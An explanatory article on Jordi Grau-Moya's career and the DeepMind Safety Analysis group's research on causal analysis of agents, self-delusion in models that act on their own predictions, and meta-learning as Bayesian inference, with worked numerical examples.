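# Jordi Grau-Moya and the research programme of Pedro Ortega's safety group at DeepMind

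## The group, its view of safety, and Grau-Moya's role

Jordi Grau-Moya is a research scientist at Google DeepMind who works on the theory of artificial agents and on how to make them safe. An agent is any system that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a program that plays a video game, a robot arm, or a chatbot that can send email. Grau-Moya joined DeepMind in June 2020 and worked in a small group under Pedro Ortega, a machine-learning researcher. From about 2019 the group tried to explain from first principles what trained agents do and why. Its members drew on causal inference, which studies what happens when someone changes one thing and leaves the rest alone. They also treated meta-learning, the training of a system on many tasks so that it picks up new ones quickly, as a kind of Bayesian statistics. Later some of them turned to universal prediction, the theory of a predictor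 that could handle any data a computer program might generate.

### Who they were

The group published under more than one name. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (March 2021) lists all nine authors under "AGI Safety Analysis". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do.) The nine were Grégoire Delétang, Grau-Moya, Miljan Martic, Tim Genewein, Tom McGrath, Vladimir Mikulik, Markus Kunesch, Shane Legg (a co-founder of DeepMind) and Ortega.

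By October 2021 the label had become "Deepmind Safety Analysis", and fewer people were listed under it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021), published that month, has nineteen authors but lists only Ortega, Kunesch, Delétang, Genewein and Grau-Moya under the group's name. Legg's affiliation is given only as DeepMind, as are those of colleagues such as Marcus Hutter and Nando de Freitas. The Safety Analysis group therefore had between five and nine members in 2021, depending on the month and on whether one counts Legg.

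### Why analyse agents

DeepMind's safety researchers opened a public blog in September 2018. Vika (2018) announced it on the forum LessWrong in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. Ortega wrote the first post with Vishal Maini. They sorted the technical problems of AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance, and said they expected their views to change over time.

Suppose a company trains a robot to clear tables in a restaurant and rewards it for every plate it removes. If the robot learns to take plates from people who are still eating, the company has a specification problem, because it rewarded something other than what it wanted. If the robot behaves well for months and then starts dropping things when someone lays a patterned tablecloth, it has a robustness problem, because it has left its safe limits in conditions that differ from its training. Assurance is about whether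 the staff can tell what the robot is responding to, ideally before anything goes wrong, and whether they can stop it. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, also grouped safety problems under these three headings in an introduction for non-specialists.

Ortega and Maini further divided assurance into monitoring and enforcement. Monitoring means inspecting a system to analyse and predict its behaviour, while enforcement means controlling or restricting it. The Safety Analysis group's research falls mostly under monitoring.

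*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, a paper with nine authors, starts from the worry that machine-learning systems become less predictable and more opaque as they become more powerful. People therefore need explanations they can understand before they can deploy such systems safely, and observation alone will often fail to supply them. The restaurant robot might clear a table because the plates are empty, or because the diners have put down their forks. These nearly always happen together, so hours of footage could fail to show which one the robot responds to. To find out, somebody has to put an empty plate in front of a diner who is still holding a fork. The group worked through six typical questions that an analyst might ask about an agent, and showed that each called for deliberate manipulation of this sort.

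Members of the group had made a related argument in their 2020 work on meta-learning. A meta-trained agent acquires a learning procedure that nobody wrote down. Knowing how the agent represents a task and what it computes can help researchers choose its architecture and training tasks, and judge whether it will behave sensibly in new situations.

None of this makes an agent safe by itself. An analyst who finds out that the robot watches forks still needs a way to retrain it, and the explanation may hold only for the tables the analyst tried. Theory partly addresses the second problem, because a proof of what any agent trained to a certain standard must compute also covers untested cases. But the proof applies only if training reached that standard, and real networks only approximate it.

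### Prediction with a hidden cause

Most of the group's theory starts from prediction. A sequence model gives probabilities for the next symbol, given the symbols so far. For the fourth symbol, this is written P(x₄ | x₁, x₂, x₃), where the bar means "given". A large language model is a sequence model whose symbols are pieces of words. An agent's interaction with its surroundings is also a sequence, of alternating actions and observations, so the same mathematics can describe it.

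Data often depends on something unobserved, which statisticians call a latent variable. It could be the topic of a conversation, the rules of an unfamiliar game, or the task a person is trying to carry out. In a simple example, coin A lands heads 25% of the time and coin B 75% of the time. Somebody picks one at random and flips it repeatedly without revealing which coin it is, so the coin's identity is the latent variable.

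Before the first flip each coin has probability 0.5, and the chance of heads is also 0.5, the average of the two. Now the coin lands heads. Bayes' rule gives the new belief in coin B. One takes the old belief, multiplies it by the probability that coin B would give to what happened, and divides by the total probability of what happened under both coins:

P(B | heads) = (0.75 × 0.5) / (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 0.375 / 0.5 = 0.75

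The predictor then weights each coin's probability of heads by its new beliefs to forecast the next flip: 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. A second head would raise the belief in coin B to 0.9 and the forecast to 0.7. A tail after that would cancel one of the heads and return the forecast to 0.625. If the coin really is B, the forecast will settle near 0.75 after many flips. The coin stays the same throughout, so the forecast changes only because the predictor is learning which coin it has.

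The group mostly scored forecasters by log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so a confident mistake gets a large penalty. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is measured in bits, and a forecaster who always answers "fifty-fifty" loses exactly 1 bit per coin flip.

Suppose three forecasters have seen the first head and must predict the next flip. The first follows Bayes' rule and answers 0.625, which gives the lowest possible average loss, 0.954 bits. The second stays at 0.5 and has a loss of 1 bit. The third concludes that this must be coin B and answers 0.75, for an average loss of about 1.009 bits, which is slightly worse than having learned nothing.

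The same holds well beyond coins. According to Ortega and colleagues, predicting from the observed past is optimal on average under log-loss, and it amounts to Bayesian prediction when latent variables govern the sequence. Training a network to lower its log-loss on thousands of such coin sequences therefore pushes it towards predicting 0.625 after one head, without being told that there are two coins. The group's meta-learning papers develop this idea. Acting on a model's predictions is harder than making them, because a model can wrongly treat its own choices as evidence. The October 2021 report addresses this difficulty.

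### From Tübingen to DeepMind

Grau-Moya came to these questions through the study of human movement. He took an engineering degree at the Polytechnic University of Catalonia in 2011, with a thesis on the dynamics of spiking neural networks, and then moved to Tübingen in Germany for a doctorate at two Max Planck institutes under Daniel Braun. Ortega was a postdoctoral fellow there from 2011 to 2013, and Genewein was at the same institutes. The three were publishing together eight years before Grau-Moya joined DeepMind. In *A Nonparametric Conjugate Prior Distribution for the Maximizing Argument*, Ortega, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2012) looked for the highest point of a function that can only be measured with noise. They put probabilities directly on where the maximum lies, whereas the usual approach is to infer the whole function first and then search it.

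In a later 2012 paper, *Risk-Sensitivity in Bayesian Sensorimotor Integration*, Grau-Moya, Ortega and Braun asked volunteers to move a cursor across a virtual workspace and hit a target on the way. The target's sideways position varied at random from trial to trial. Volunteers sometimes saw it clearly, sometimes as a brief blurred flash, and sometimes not at all, so the position was a latent variable they had to estimate. In one block of trials they moved freely. In the other two the apparatus resisted their movement, less on the left in one block and less on the right in the other.

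With no resistance, the volunteers roughly followed Bayes' rule, relying more on their expectations as the visual evidence got worse. When resistance was added, all but one of them drifted towards the easier side. The drift grew with their uncertainty and disappeared when they could see the target. A decision-maker who fully trusts a probabilistic model and maximises expected value might also trade accuracy against effort, but in this task the resulting bias should stay the same size however blurred the target is. Grau-Moya and colleagues concluded that people only partly trust their own model, and depart further from it when its predictions are vague. They called this risk-sensitivity.

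The same three authors returned to the subject four years later in *Decision-Making under Ambiguity Is Modulated by Visual Framing* (Grau-Moya, Ortega and Braun, 2016), a study of how people choose when they do not know the probabilities. They compared drawing from an urn with aiming at partly covered targets, and found that how the stimulus looked mattered more than whether the task involved movement.

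The other half of the Tübingen work concerned limited resources. In his doctoral thesis, Grau Moya (2016), in *Decision-Making under Bounded Rationality and Model Uncertainty*, began from the textbook theory in which a rational agent works out the expected utility of every available action and picks the best. He had two complaints. Real decision-makers, human or artificial, cannot afford to evaluate everything, and their models of the world are always somewhat wrong. For the first he adopted a model that Ortega and Braun had already developed, which charges a decision-maker for moving away from a default way of behaving. If p₀(x) is the default probability of action x and U(x) is its utility, the agent chooses new probabilities p(x) that maximise

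Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/α) Σ p(x) log [p(x) / p₀(x)]

The first sum is the expected utility. The second measures how far the new behaviour departs from the default, and represents the amount of thinking required. The number α sets how much thinking the agent can do. The solution gives each action a probability proportional to p₀(x) × exp(αU(x)). With two actions worth 1 and 0 and an even default, the agent picks the better one 50% of the time when α = 0, 73% when α = 1 and more than 99% when α = 5. The thesis uses the same kind of penalty for distrust of one's own model, but applies it to departures from a belief.

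*Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making* (2015), which Grau-Moya wrote with Genewein, Leibfried and Braun but without Ortega, took up the theme of limited resources. None of this work was called safety research, but it gave Grau-Moya long practice in specifying an ideal decision-maker and measuring how real behaviour differs from it, which is close to what the Safety Analysis group later did with neural networks. The acknowledgements in his thesis suggest how much of this he owed to Ortega. He thanks a "Pedro", surely Ortega, for teaching him and challenging him with new ideas, and calls him a lifelong friend. He also thanks a "Tim", presumably Genewein, for countless hours of research and fun.

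Grau-Moya defended the thesis in June 2017. He then spent three years at PROWLER.io, a Cambridge company that later became Secondmind, working on methods for making the behaviour of artificial agents adjustable. He then rejoined Ortega and Genewein at DeepMind.

### Who wrote what, and what became of the group

Grau-Moya is not listed as an author on the two papers that founded the group's account of meta-learning, published in 2019, before he arrived, and in 2020. He is joint first author of the March 2021 report with Delétang and Martic, and a note marks the three as equal contributors. His contribution to the October report is harder to judge. He is listed fifth of nineteen authors, and the asterisk beside his name indicates his team, not his share of the work. Ortega, who had been publishing on the underlying problem for years, is listed first.

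Grau-Moya has a more prominent role in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), which is about training neural networks to approximate an ideal universal predictor. He is the first of four equal contributors, and neither Ortega nor Legg is an author.

Ortega had left by then. His *CV and Bio* lists him at DeepMind from 2016 to 2022, then as vice-president of research at Kosen Labs and, from 2023, at his own company, Daios AI, in London. The Cambridge Machine Learning Group's *Pedro Ortega* page also lists him as the founder of Daios, which it describes as an AGI startup. The March 2026 news on his home page includes an item titled "Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation", which joins two of the group's themes.

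The fate of the group as a unit is less clear. By early 2025, Google DeepMind's main team for technical work on severe harms from AI was the AGI Safety & Alignment Team. Its members trace it to two earlier teams, Alignment and Scalable Alignment, and do not mention Safety Analysis. Genewein and Delétang both co-authored work with Grau-Moya in 2024, so the collaboration continued after Ortega left, though perhaps not under the same name.

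Grau-Moya describes his aim as understanding the basic mechanisms that let people analyse and create safe agents. His more specific views on AI risk have to be found in the papers. The March 2021 report is the best source, since he was one of its lead authors and it explicitly justifies studying agents on safety grounds.

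## Telling causes from correlations in what agents do

In the table-clearing robot's restaurant, empty plates and idle forks are correlated because the end of a meal causes both, although neither causes the other. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder.

Suppose 40% of the plates in the room are empty, but 95% of the plates next to an idle fork are. Someone who notices an idle fork should put the chance that its plate is empty at 95%. Updating on an observed value is called conditioning, written P(empty | fork down). Now suppose a waiter takes every diner's fork and puts it down. This doesn't empty any plates, so the chance that a given plate is empty is still 40%. Setting a variable from outside is called an intervention, written P(empty | do(fork down)). It cuts the variable off from its usual causes, so the variable's value is no longer evidence about them.

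The Safety Analysis group used the distinction between causes and correlations in two 2021 reports. The March report applied it to an analyst studying an agent from outside, and the October report applied it to a model that has to interpret a history containing its own actions.

### An analyst studying an agent

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* treats the agent as a black box. The analyst puts a trained agent into a simulator and records complete runs (rollouts). All the randomness in a run comes from one seed, so the analyst can rewind to any step, change one thing and let the run continue from there. The analyst then picks a few variables, such as where the reward is and which way the agent turned, and draws up a causal model of which could affect which. The analyst gets the probabilities by counting rollouts. A program can then calculate what to expect after observing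 a variable's value, what to expect after setting it, and what would have happened in a past run if the value had been different.

The group tried the method on six questions, each in a small two-dimensional grid.

| Question about the agent | What the analyst changes |
|---|---|
| Does the reward guide it, or something that goes with the reward? | The side the reward is on |
| Does it remember a cue internally, or store it in its surroundings? | The agent's position, by pushing it |
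| Does it solve every task of a kind, or only some? | The part of the room that holds the reward |
| What would it have done in another setting? | Which of two gates is open, in a model built from similar agents |
| Which of two agents leads and which copies? | One agent's step |
| Which chain of causes produces a decision? | Whether a door is open, and whether the agent takes the key |

The group studied the reward question in a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the end of one arm and a floor of either grass or sand. They trained agent A only in mazes where each floor type was always paired with the same pill side, and agent B in all four combinations of floor and side. (The paper's description pairs sand with the left arm, but in its results agent A turns left on grass. The numbers here follow the results.) Both agents look competent to an analyst who only watches them in the paired mazes.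 Their differences appear over 1,000 rollouts in which the analyst sometimes switches the pill or the floor.

| Probability of turning left | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| The pill is seen on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| The analyst places the pill on the left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| The analyst makes the floor grass | 0.996 | 0.515 |

Agent A follows the floor and agent B follows the pill. The arithmetic behind the first two rows differs only in how it weights the floors:

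P(left | pill left) = Σ P(left | floor, pill left) × P(floor | pill left)

P(left | do(pill left)) = Σ P(left | floor, pill left) × P(floor)

In matched mazes a pill on the left always comes with grass, so the first sum includes only grass. When the analyst places the pill, the floor no longer depends on it, so grass and sand each get a weight of about one half. Agent A turns left about 99.6% of the time on grass and about 1.3% of the time on sand, for an average of roughly 0.50. The reported figure is a little higher, presumably because the sampled floors were not split exactly evenly. An agent like A would pass any test drawn from its training mazes but fail about half the time in mazes where the floor and the pill were unrelated.

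In the memory test, an agent that could see only one tile around itself passed a cue, walked up a wide corridor and then had to turn to the side the cue indicated. One agent had an internal memory and the other had none, yet both reached the correct end at least 97% of the time. The agent without memory walked along the wall on the correct side, so its position stored the answer. When the analyst pushed each agent to the opposite wall after a grass cue, the agent with memory still succeeded with probability 0.996, while the other agent's probability of success fell to 0.107.

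Watching agents sometimes doesn't show which one is influencing the other. In the leader-and-copier test, a red and a blue agent step left or right at the same moment, and the copier usually matches the leader. However often they match, the probability that blue leads stays at 0.5. If the analyst forces red to the left and blue still goes right, that probability rises to 0.82.

The demonstrations are convincing partly because the group built the agents and knew what was wrong with them. In the grass-sand maze, the floor is easy to spot as a possible cause. With an unfamiliar agent, a person must first think of the right hypothesis, and the group concedes that this takes ingenuity and much labour and that it is unclear how to automate it. The report also gives no confidence intervals. The method works best with a simulator that can rewind, which nobody has for a robot in a real kitchen. Without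 one, the analyst must reason from similar agents. In the gate test, the group's model gave a probability of 0.992 that an unknown agent seen taking a red pill would also have taken one behind the other gate, but the model allowed for only two kinds of agent, those that prefer red and those that prefer green.

The report said that the approach should carry over to language models such as GPT-3. A recent study of a language-model agent suggests that it does, and that researchers still need to intervene even when they can look inside the network, because the information they find there may have little to do with what the network does next. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the model gpt-oss-20b in a grid with a key and a locked door. Before the model began to reason, they could read from its internal activity whether it held the key, with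 100% accuracy in unfamiliar states. Yet editing that activity gave them only limited control over the model's next move. When they replaced its written reasoning with reasoning from another decision, the move usually followed the transplanted text.

### A model that acts on its own predictions

Suppose somebody records an expert at work and trains a sequence model on the recordings. The model can predict the expert's next action, so an obvious way to build an agent is to have the model carry out the actions it predicts. Ortega and colleagues showed that this can fail when the expert knew something the recordings leave out.

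Their smallest example has two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog, with equal chances either way round. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the correct box. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert had been told. A model trained on them will predict that the expert opens box 1 half the time. If the expert does open box 1, the model can work out where the prize is:

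P(prize in 1 | opens 1) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1

This is correct, because the expert's choice reveals what the expert knew. When the model chooses for itself, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks at random and opens box 1. If it conditions on that choice as it did on the expert's, it again predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, and it would have been just as certain had it opened box 2. This error of treating one's own action as evidence about the world is called self-delusion.

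The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention. A random pick has no connection with the prize's location, so each location keeps its probability of one half:

P(prize | do(opens 1)) = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5

More recordings would not help, because they do not show which calculation applies. If a stagehand secretly put the prize into whichever box the player chose, the recordings would look the same, but the player's choice would determine where the prize was, and certainty would be justified. Calculating the effect of an intervention requires knowing what causes what.

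The error compounds over many rounds. The report's next example is a five-armed bandit, a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A model of this expert initially assigns each arm a probability of 0.20 of being the best. It pulls arm 3 and wins nothing.

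Conditioning on both the pull and the loss, the model multiplies its old belief in each arm by the chance that the expert would have pulled arm 3 and by the chance of losing:

Arm 3 is best: 0.20 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.030

Any other given arm is best: 0.20 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015

There are four other arms, so the belief in arm 3 becomes 0.030 / (0.030 + 4 × 0.015) = 0.33. The model has lost and is now more confident in the arm that lost. If it treats the pull as an intervention, the factors 0.6 and 0.1 drop out:

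Arm 3 is best: 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05

Any other given arm is best: 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15

The belief in arm 3 falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 4 × 0.15) = 0.08, as it should after a loss.

With these numbers, each losing pull under conditioning doubles the odds that the pulled arm is the best, relative to any other arm. After five straight losses on arm 3, the model would assign an 89% probability to arm 3 being the best, compared with about 0.1% under intervention.

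Ortega and colleagues report six runs of 20 rounds each, in which arm 1 was the best. Of the three models that used conditioning, one pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, another settled mostly on arm 2, and the third found arm 1. All three models that used intervention tried several arms and ended up mostly on arm 1. Six runs are too few to show how often conditioning fails, but they illustrate what the arithmetic predicts. Acting with interventions amounts to Thompson sampling, a method in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current belief, and acts as the expert would if that hypothesis were true.

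Language models face the same difficulty because they predict each word from text that includes the words they have already produced. The report opens with an imagined fast-food chatbot that says the menu has cheeseburgers, accepts the correction that it has tacos, and then says cheeseburgers again when the customer repeats the question. In the text a model learned from, whoever wrote that cheeseburgers were on the menu had probably seen it, while the chatbot was only guessing.

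The problem would go away if the boxes were made of glass, because the model's choice could then add nothing to what it already saw, and conditioning and intervention would give the same answer. More generally, the error shrinks as observations reveal the task, and the group thought many practical domains might be informative enough to make it negligible. The error matters most when the evidence is ambiguous and the agent cannot gather more.

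### What later researchers made of self-delusion

Seven months later, DeepMind published an agent of the kind the report had warned about. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained one network, Gato, on recordings from 604 tasks, from Atari games to stacking blocks with a robot arm. They cite the report and accept its argument that when several tasks look alike, Gato's own actions can steer it into solving the wrong one. To prevent this, they started each run with a recording of somebody succeeding at the intended task, which gives the model real evidence about what it is supposed to do.

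This endorsement was hardly independent, since four of Gato's authors also co-wrote the 2021 report, and Reed and colleagues thank Ortega for advice on self-delusion. The case for the remedy also rests mostly on theory. In early tests on new environments, Gato did not do significantly better with such recordings, though Reed and colleagues point out that its short context could hold only a small part of a demonstration.

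The idea soon entered the wider literature on causality, and the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains it with the prize-or-frog game. The most substantial response is *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024), which accepts the diagnosis and gives a plausible example from language models. A model asked who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell". It then treats the guess in its context as though someone who knew the answer had written it, and generates text defending it.

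To cure the delusion, Ortega and colleagues proposed factual and counterfactual teaching, a training method that needs an expert on hand who knows the hidden facts. Douglas and colleagues argue that it is enough to retrain the model on its own actions and their results. In the box game, after the model has opened boxes at random many times, its new recordings show a frog about half the time, and conditioning on a choice gives the correct probability of 0.5. They prove that repeated retraining removes the delusion in an idealised setting, and small experiments gave the same result. However, the results used for retraining have to come from the world, because text the model generates by itself doesn't show what its actions actually caused. Ortega and colleagues had warned that adding a model's own text to its training data would merely confirm its delusions.

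Douglas and colleagues found a related error, in which the hidden variable is the agent's own skill. In their card game, a player makes three choices between a diamond and a heart. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. Among players who choose at random, two-thirds of the winners started with a heart, because few who started with a diamond followed it with two more. A model that imitates these winners will therefore usually open with a heart, as if it were likely to blunder later, although it could win every time by playing diamonds.

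Something similar may happen in large language models. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep a running total over many turns and inserted wrong answers into the record of their earlier replies. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did at turn 100, and larger models were still affected. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. But the accuracy of Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't drop, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning trained these models to complete the task rather than produce likely text, or because they work out each turn afresh.

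Other results fit the theory less well. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, found that failed attempts in the context lowered the performance of 11 models by 10–20%. The effect persisted even when feedback, or the model's own check, had identified the attempt as wrong. If the model had only been mistaking its earlier answer for evidence, learning that the answer was wrong should have removed the effect, so some of the damage probably comes from copying the form of the failed attempt. Models also do not always follow reasoning that appears to be their own. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that an error planted in a model's reasoning, on questions it had previously answered correctly, led to a wrong answer in about 28% of cases. In the rest, the model either corrected the error or reached the right answer despite it.

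In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) inserted "Yes" or "No" as a model's answer to a question, such as whether chess is a sport, then measured how this changed its answer to another question about chess. The inserted word shifted later answers in all 22 models he tested, and removing one direction from a model's internal activity eliminated at least 83% of the effect. This is close to the report's distinction, since a word the experimenter chose is no evidence about chess. But Armstrong's main set-up asked the model to play a person answering a survey, and a person's first answer is evidence about their other opinions, so some of the shift may be good role-play.

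Whether a model can avoid self-delusion depends partly on whether it can tell its own words from other people's. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) found little sign of this ability in models trained only to predict text, but did find it in models trained further as assistants. Each of five assistant models was more certain of the next word when reading its own replies than when reading another model's replies to the same questions. The assistants therefore have some of the information they would need to treat their own words as interventions, but the result does not show that they use it that way. Greater certainty after reading their own text could even make a mistaken guess harder to correct.

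Sinha and colleagues, Armstrong, and Asvin G. and Lindsey worked largely independently of the DeepMind report, and none of them mentions it when discussing earlier research. Their findings make the report's concern more plausible but don't test its central claim. A test would give a model the same words twice, once as its own guess and once from someone who knew the answer, and check whether it relies less on the guess. Asvin G. and Lindsey came closest to this test, but they measured certainty rather than reliance, and they did not study agents whose own words alternate with search results and files.

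## Meta-learning as Bayesian inference

The training method that Ortega and colleagues proposed in October 2021 to correct self-delusion builds on a result in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019). In theory, a single network with memory, trained on many different tasks, learns to behave as if it were doing Bayesian inference about which task it faces, although nobody has programmed Bayes' rule into it.

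### What training on many tasks produces

The trainer picks a task at random, generates a sequence from it, and has the network predict each symbol from the ones before. The trainer then adjusts the network's weights to lower its log-loss, resets the network's memory and picks another task. The network's input never identifies the task. After training, the weights stay fixed, so the network can adapt to a new sequence only through its memory.

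Let π(sequence) be the probability that the network gives to a whole sequence. Its average loss in training is

−Σ P(task) × P(sequence | task) × log π(sequence)

where the sum runs over all tasks and sequences. Because the network cannot see the task, π(sequence) is the same whichever task produced the sequence. Adding up over the tasks first therefore gives

−Σ P(sequence) × log π(sequence), where P(sequence) = Σ P(task) × P(sequence | task)

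P(sequence) is the Bayesian mixture over tasks, or simply how often the sequence turns up in training. By a standard result called Gibbs' inequality, the loss is lowest when π(sequence) equals P(sequence) for every sequence. The best predictor therefore reproduces the mixture, and the rules of probability fix its forecast of the next symbol:

P(next | past) = Σ P(task | past) × P(next | task, past)

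Each task's forecast counts in proportion to the current belief in that task, just as in the two-coin example.

Counting gives the same answer. Suppose the training set has 1,600 sequences, 800 from coin A (25% heads) and 800 from coin B (75% heads). About 200 of coin A's sequences and 600 of coin B's begin with a head. Of these 800 sequences, about 50 + 450 = 500 continue with another head, which is 62.5%. The network cannot distinguish these sequences after one flip, so its best forecast for all of them is 0.625, and it reaches the Bayesian answer just by matching this frequency.

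A predictor of this kind also learns quickly. Over a sequence of any length, it loses at most −log₂ P(task) bits more than a forecaster who knew the task from the start. This bound is 1 bit for two equally likely coins and about 10 bits for a thousand equally likely tasks.

If all possible biases of the coin are equally likely at the start, the ideal predicted probability of heads on the next flip is (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2). The network therefore needs to store only the two counts, not every flip. Ortega and colleagues trained a small network on 100,000 sequences of ten such flips and plotted its memory states in two dimensions. The states formed a grid much like a table of the two counts.

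The proof assumes that the network can represent the mixture and that training finds the best solution. Ortega and colleagues conceded that this was a very strong assumption. If the tasks have no regularities to exploit, the number of histories a network must tell apart grows exponentially with sequence length. The proof also does not cover sequences unlike those in training, such as much longer ones.

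### Networks compared with exact Bayesian agents

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested the theory on 14 tasks simple enough to have known optimal solutions. In ten, the network predicted random draws, such as coin flips, three-way choices or numbers from a bell curve. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which an agent must balance trying an arm to learn more against pulling the arm that looks best. Each episode had 20 steps and a new hidden setting, such as the coin's bias.

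For the prediction tasks, Mikulik and colleagues measured how much the network's probabilities differed from the exact Bayesian ones at each step. For the bandits, they compared rewards, since different strategies can be equally good. They trained ten networks per task and tested them on 500 episodes. The trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the optimal agents, and networks that had differed early in training later behaved alike. Networks that could see only the last few observations often did much worse, as the theory predicts for networks that cannot represent the solution.

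Two systems can behave alike but work differently inside, so the researchers also compared the agents' memory states. They gave both agents the same history and trained a small network to translate one agent's state into the other's. Then they checked whether the translated state matched the real one, and whether it led to the same prediction or action.

Translating from the network to the Bayesian agent worked well, but the reverse sometimes failed, probably because the trained network keeps unnecessary distinctions. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave the Bayesian agent in the same state, because it only counts heads and tails, but they may leave the network in two different states. A translator given only the counts cannot tell which of the two is right.

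Some of the structural evidence is weaker than it looks, because untrained networks gave similar results. Two to four dimensions captured 88–97% of the variation in the trained networks' memory, which had 64 or 512 dimensions, but they captured 93–98% before any training. Untrained networks' states often translated well too, probably because even a random network retains some information about all its past inputs. The matching outputs are therefore better evidence of learning than the matching states.

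Later experiments used harder tasks. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, describe networks trained on coins whose bias changed at unannounced moments. Over 256 flips, their total loss differed from that of the exact Bayesian algorithm by about a hundredth of a bit. In psychology, *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) proposes such networks as models of human thinking.

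### Predicting an agent from its training data

This view is attractive for safety because the training data determine the agent's prior. Suppose the trainer had used coin B in 90% of the sequences instead of half. An ideal network would then forecast heads with probability 0.70 before the first flip and 0.73 after one head, compared with 0.50 and 0.625 for the even mix. Anyone who knows the mix can calculate these forecasts without inspecting or running the network. Mikulik and colleagues also hoped that researchers could group agents that compute the same thing, so that a finding about one agent would apply to its whole group.

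This is much harder with a large language model, because nobody can list the tasks in a large part of the internet or say how common each one is. Meta-learning can also happen unintentionally. Ortega and colleagues showed that a network with limited memory, trained on one endless stream of data, must keep returning to some memory state. The stretches between returns act like sequences from different tasks, so training on the stream becomes meta-learning. The trainer has little control over what the network learns to infer, and they considered this an open safety problem.

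### Teaching an agent that its actions are interventions

An agent that learns from rewards, as in the bandit experiments, chooses its own actions during training and sees their results. Imitation is harder because an expert's actions may reflect something the agent cannot see. In the October 2021 report, Ortega and colleagues dealt with this by scoring the agent in two ways.

In factual teaching, which applies to observations, the agent predicts what it will see, and its loss depends on what it then sees. In counterfactual teaching, which applies to actions, the agent predicts what the expert would do and takes an action sampled from that prediction. The expert, who knows the hidden facts, then reveals what they would have done, and the agent's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. The episode continues from the agent's action, and the expert's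 choice affects only the loss. The 2019 report had described much the same procedure as a way to train a Thompson sampler. The 2021 report named the two kinds of teaching and proved that they produce the right beliefs.

In 1,000 training rounds of the box game, the agent would open box 1 about 500 times and find the prize about 250 times. Factual teaching therefore trains it to expect the prize with probability 0.5. Recordings of the expert would show a prize every time. If the game has a second round and the prize stays where it is, the expert will choose box 2 whenever the agent has found a frog in box 1, so counterfactual teaching trains the agent to switch.

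The proof depends on one factor cancelling. After a single action and observation, the share of training episodes with a given task and history is

P(task) × P(action) × P(observation | task, action)

The agent chose its action without knowing the task, so P(action) is the same for every task and cancels when one compares tasks. Only the observation changes the belief about the task, exactly as if the action were an intervention. In recordings of an expert who knew the task, P(action) is replaced by P(action | task), which differs between tasks, so the action also counts as evidence.

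Recordings cannot replace an expert who responds to whatever the agent does. Suppose a recording shows the expert opening box 1, but the agent in training opens box 2. The recording doesn't show what would have happened next. The trainer could switch to a recording in which the expert opened box 2, but that expert knew box 2 held the prize, so the agent would always win and the delusion would return. Even a dataset containing every possible sequence would have this problem. The trainer has to make assumptions about what the expert knew, and Ortega and colleagues left open how to build those assumptions into meta-learning.

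Later proposals, such as the retraining that Douglas and colleagues suggested, avoid the problem by letting the agent act and learn from the results. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 proposal by Ortega in which the agent updates its beliefs only on the world's responses. Ortega proved a finite bound on the total divergence between the agent's actions and those it is meant to imitate. Nobody had tested the proposal experimentally by May 2026, and training such an agent would require an environment or a simulator. Genewein and colleagues still regard finding a principled method that works at scale as an open challenge.

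### Agents that respond to risk and ambiguity

A Bayes-optimal agent maximises only its average result. It is therefore indifferent between a guaranteed payoff of 0 and an even chance of winning or losing 1, which may be unwise if its training simulator was slightly wrong. The 2019 report suggested that changing how the training data are generated could produce more cautious agents. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues worked out how to do this in *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022). Grau-Moya, who shared first authorship with Delétang and Kunesch, had earlier studied the subject in Tübingen, in experiments on people who distrusted their own estimates.

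The paper separates risk, where the agent knows the probabilities, from ambiguity, where it does not. To teach an attitude to risk, the trainer rigs the environment according to the agent's own estimates of value. If T(outcome) is the natural probability of an outcome and V(outcome) is the agent's estimate of its value, the rigged probability is proportional to

T(outcome) × exp(β × V(outcome))

Training produces bad outcomes more often when β is negative and good ones more often when β is positive. Take a box with five green marbles worth 1 each and five red ones worth −1. With β = −0.5, the agent draws green only 27% of the time, so the average value is −0.46. A box of white marbles worth 0 still averages 0 because every marble has the same value. The agent therefore learns to avoid variable payoffs. For small β, its valuation is roughly the mean plus β times the variance, which is −0.5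 for the red and green box.

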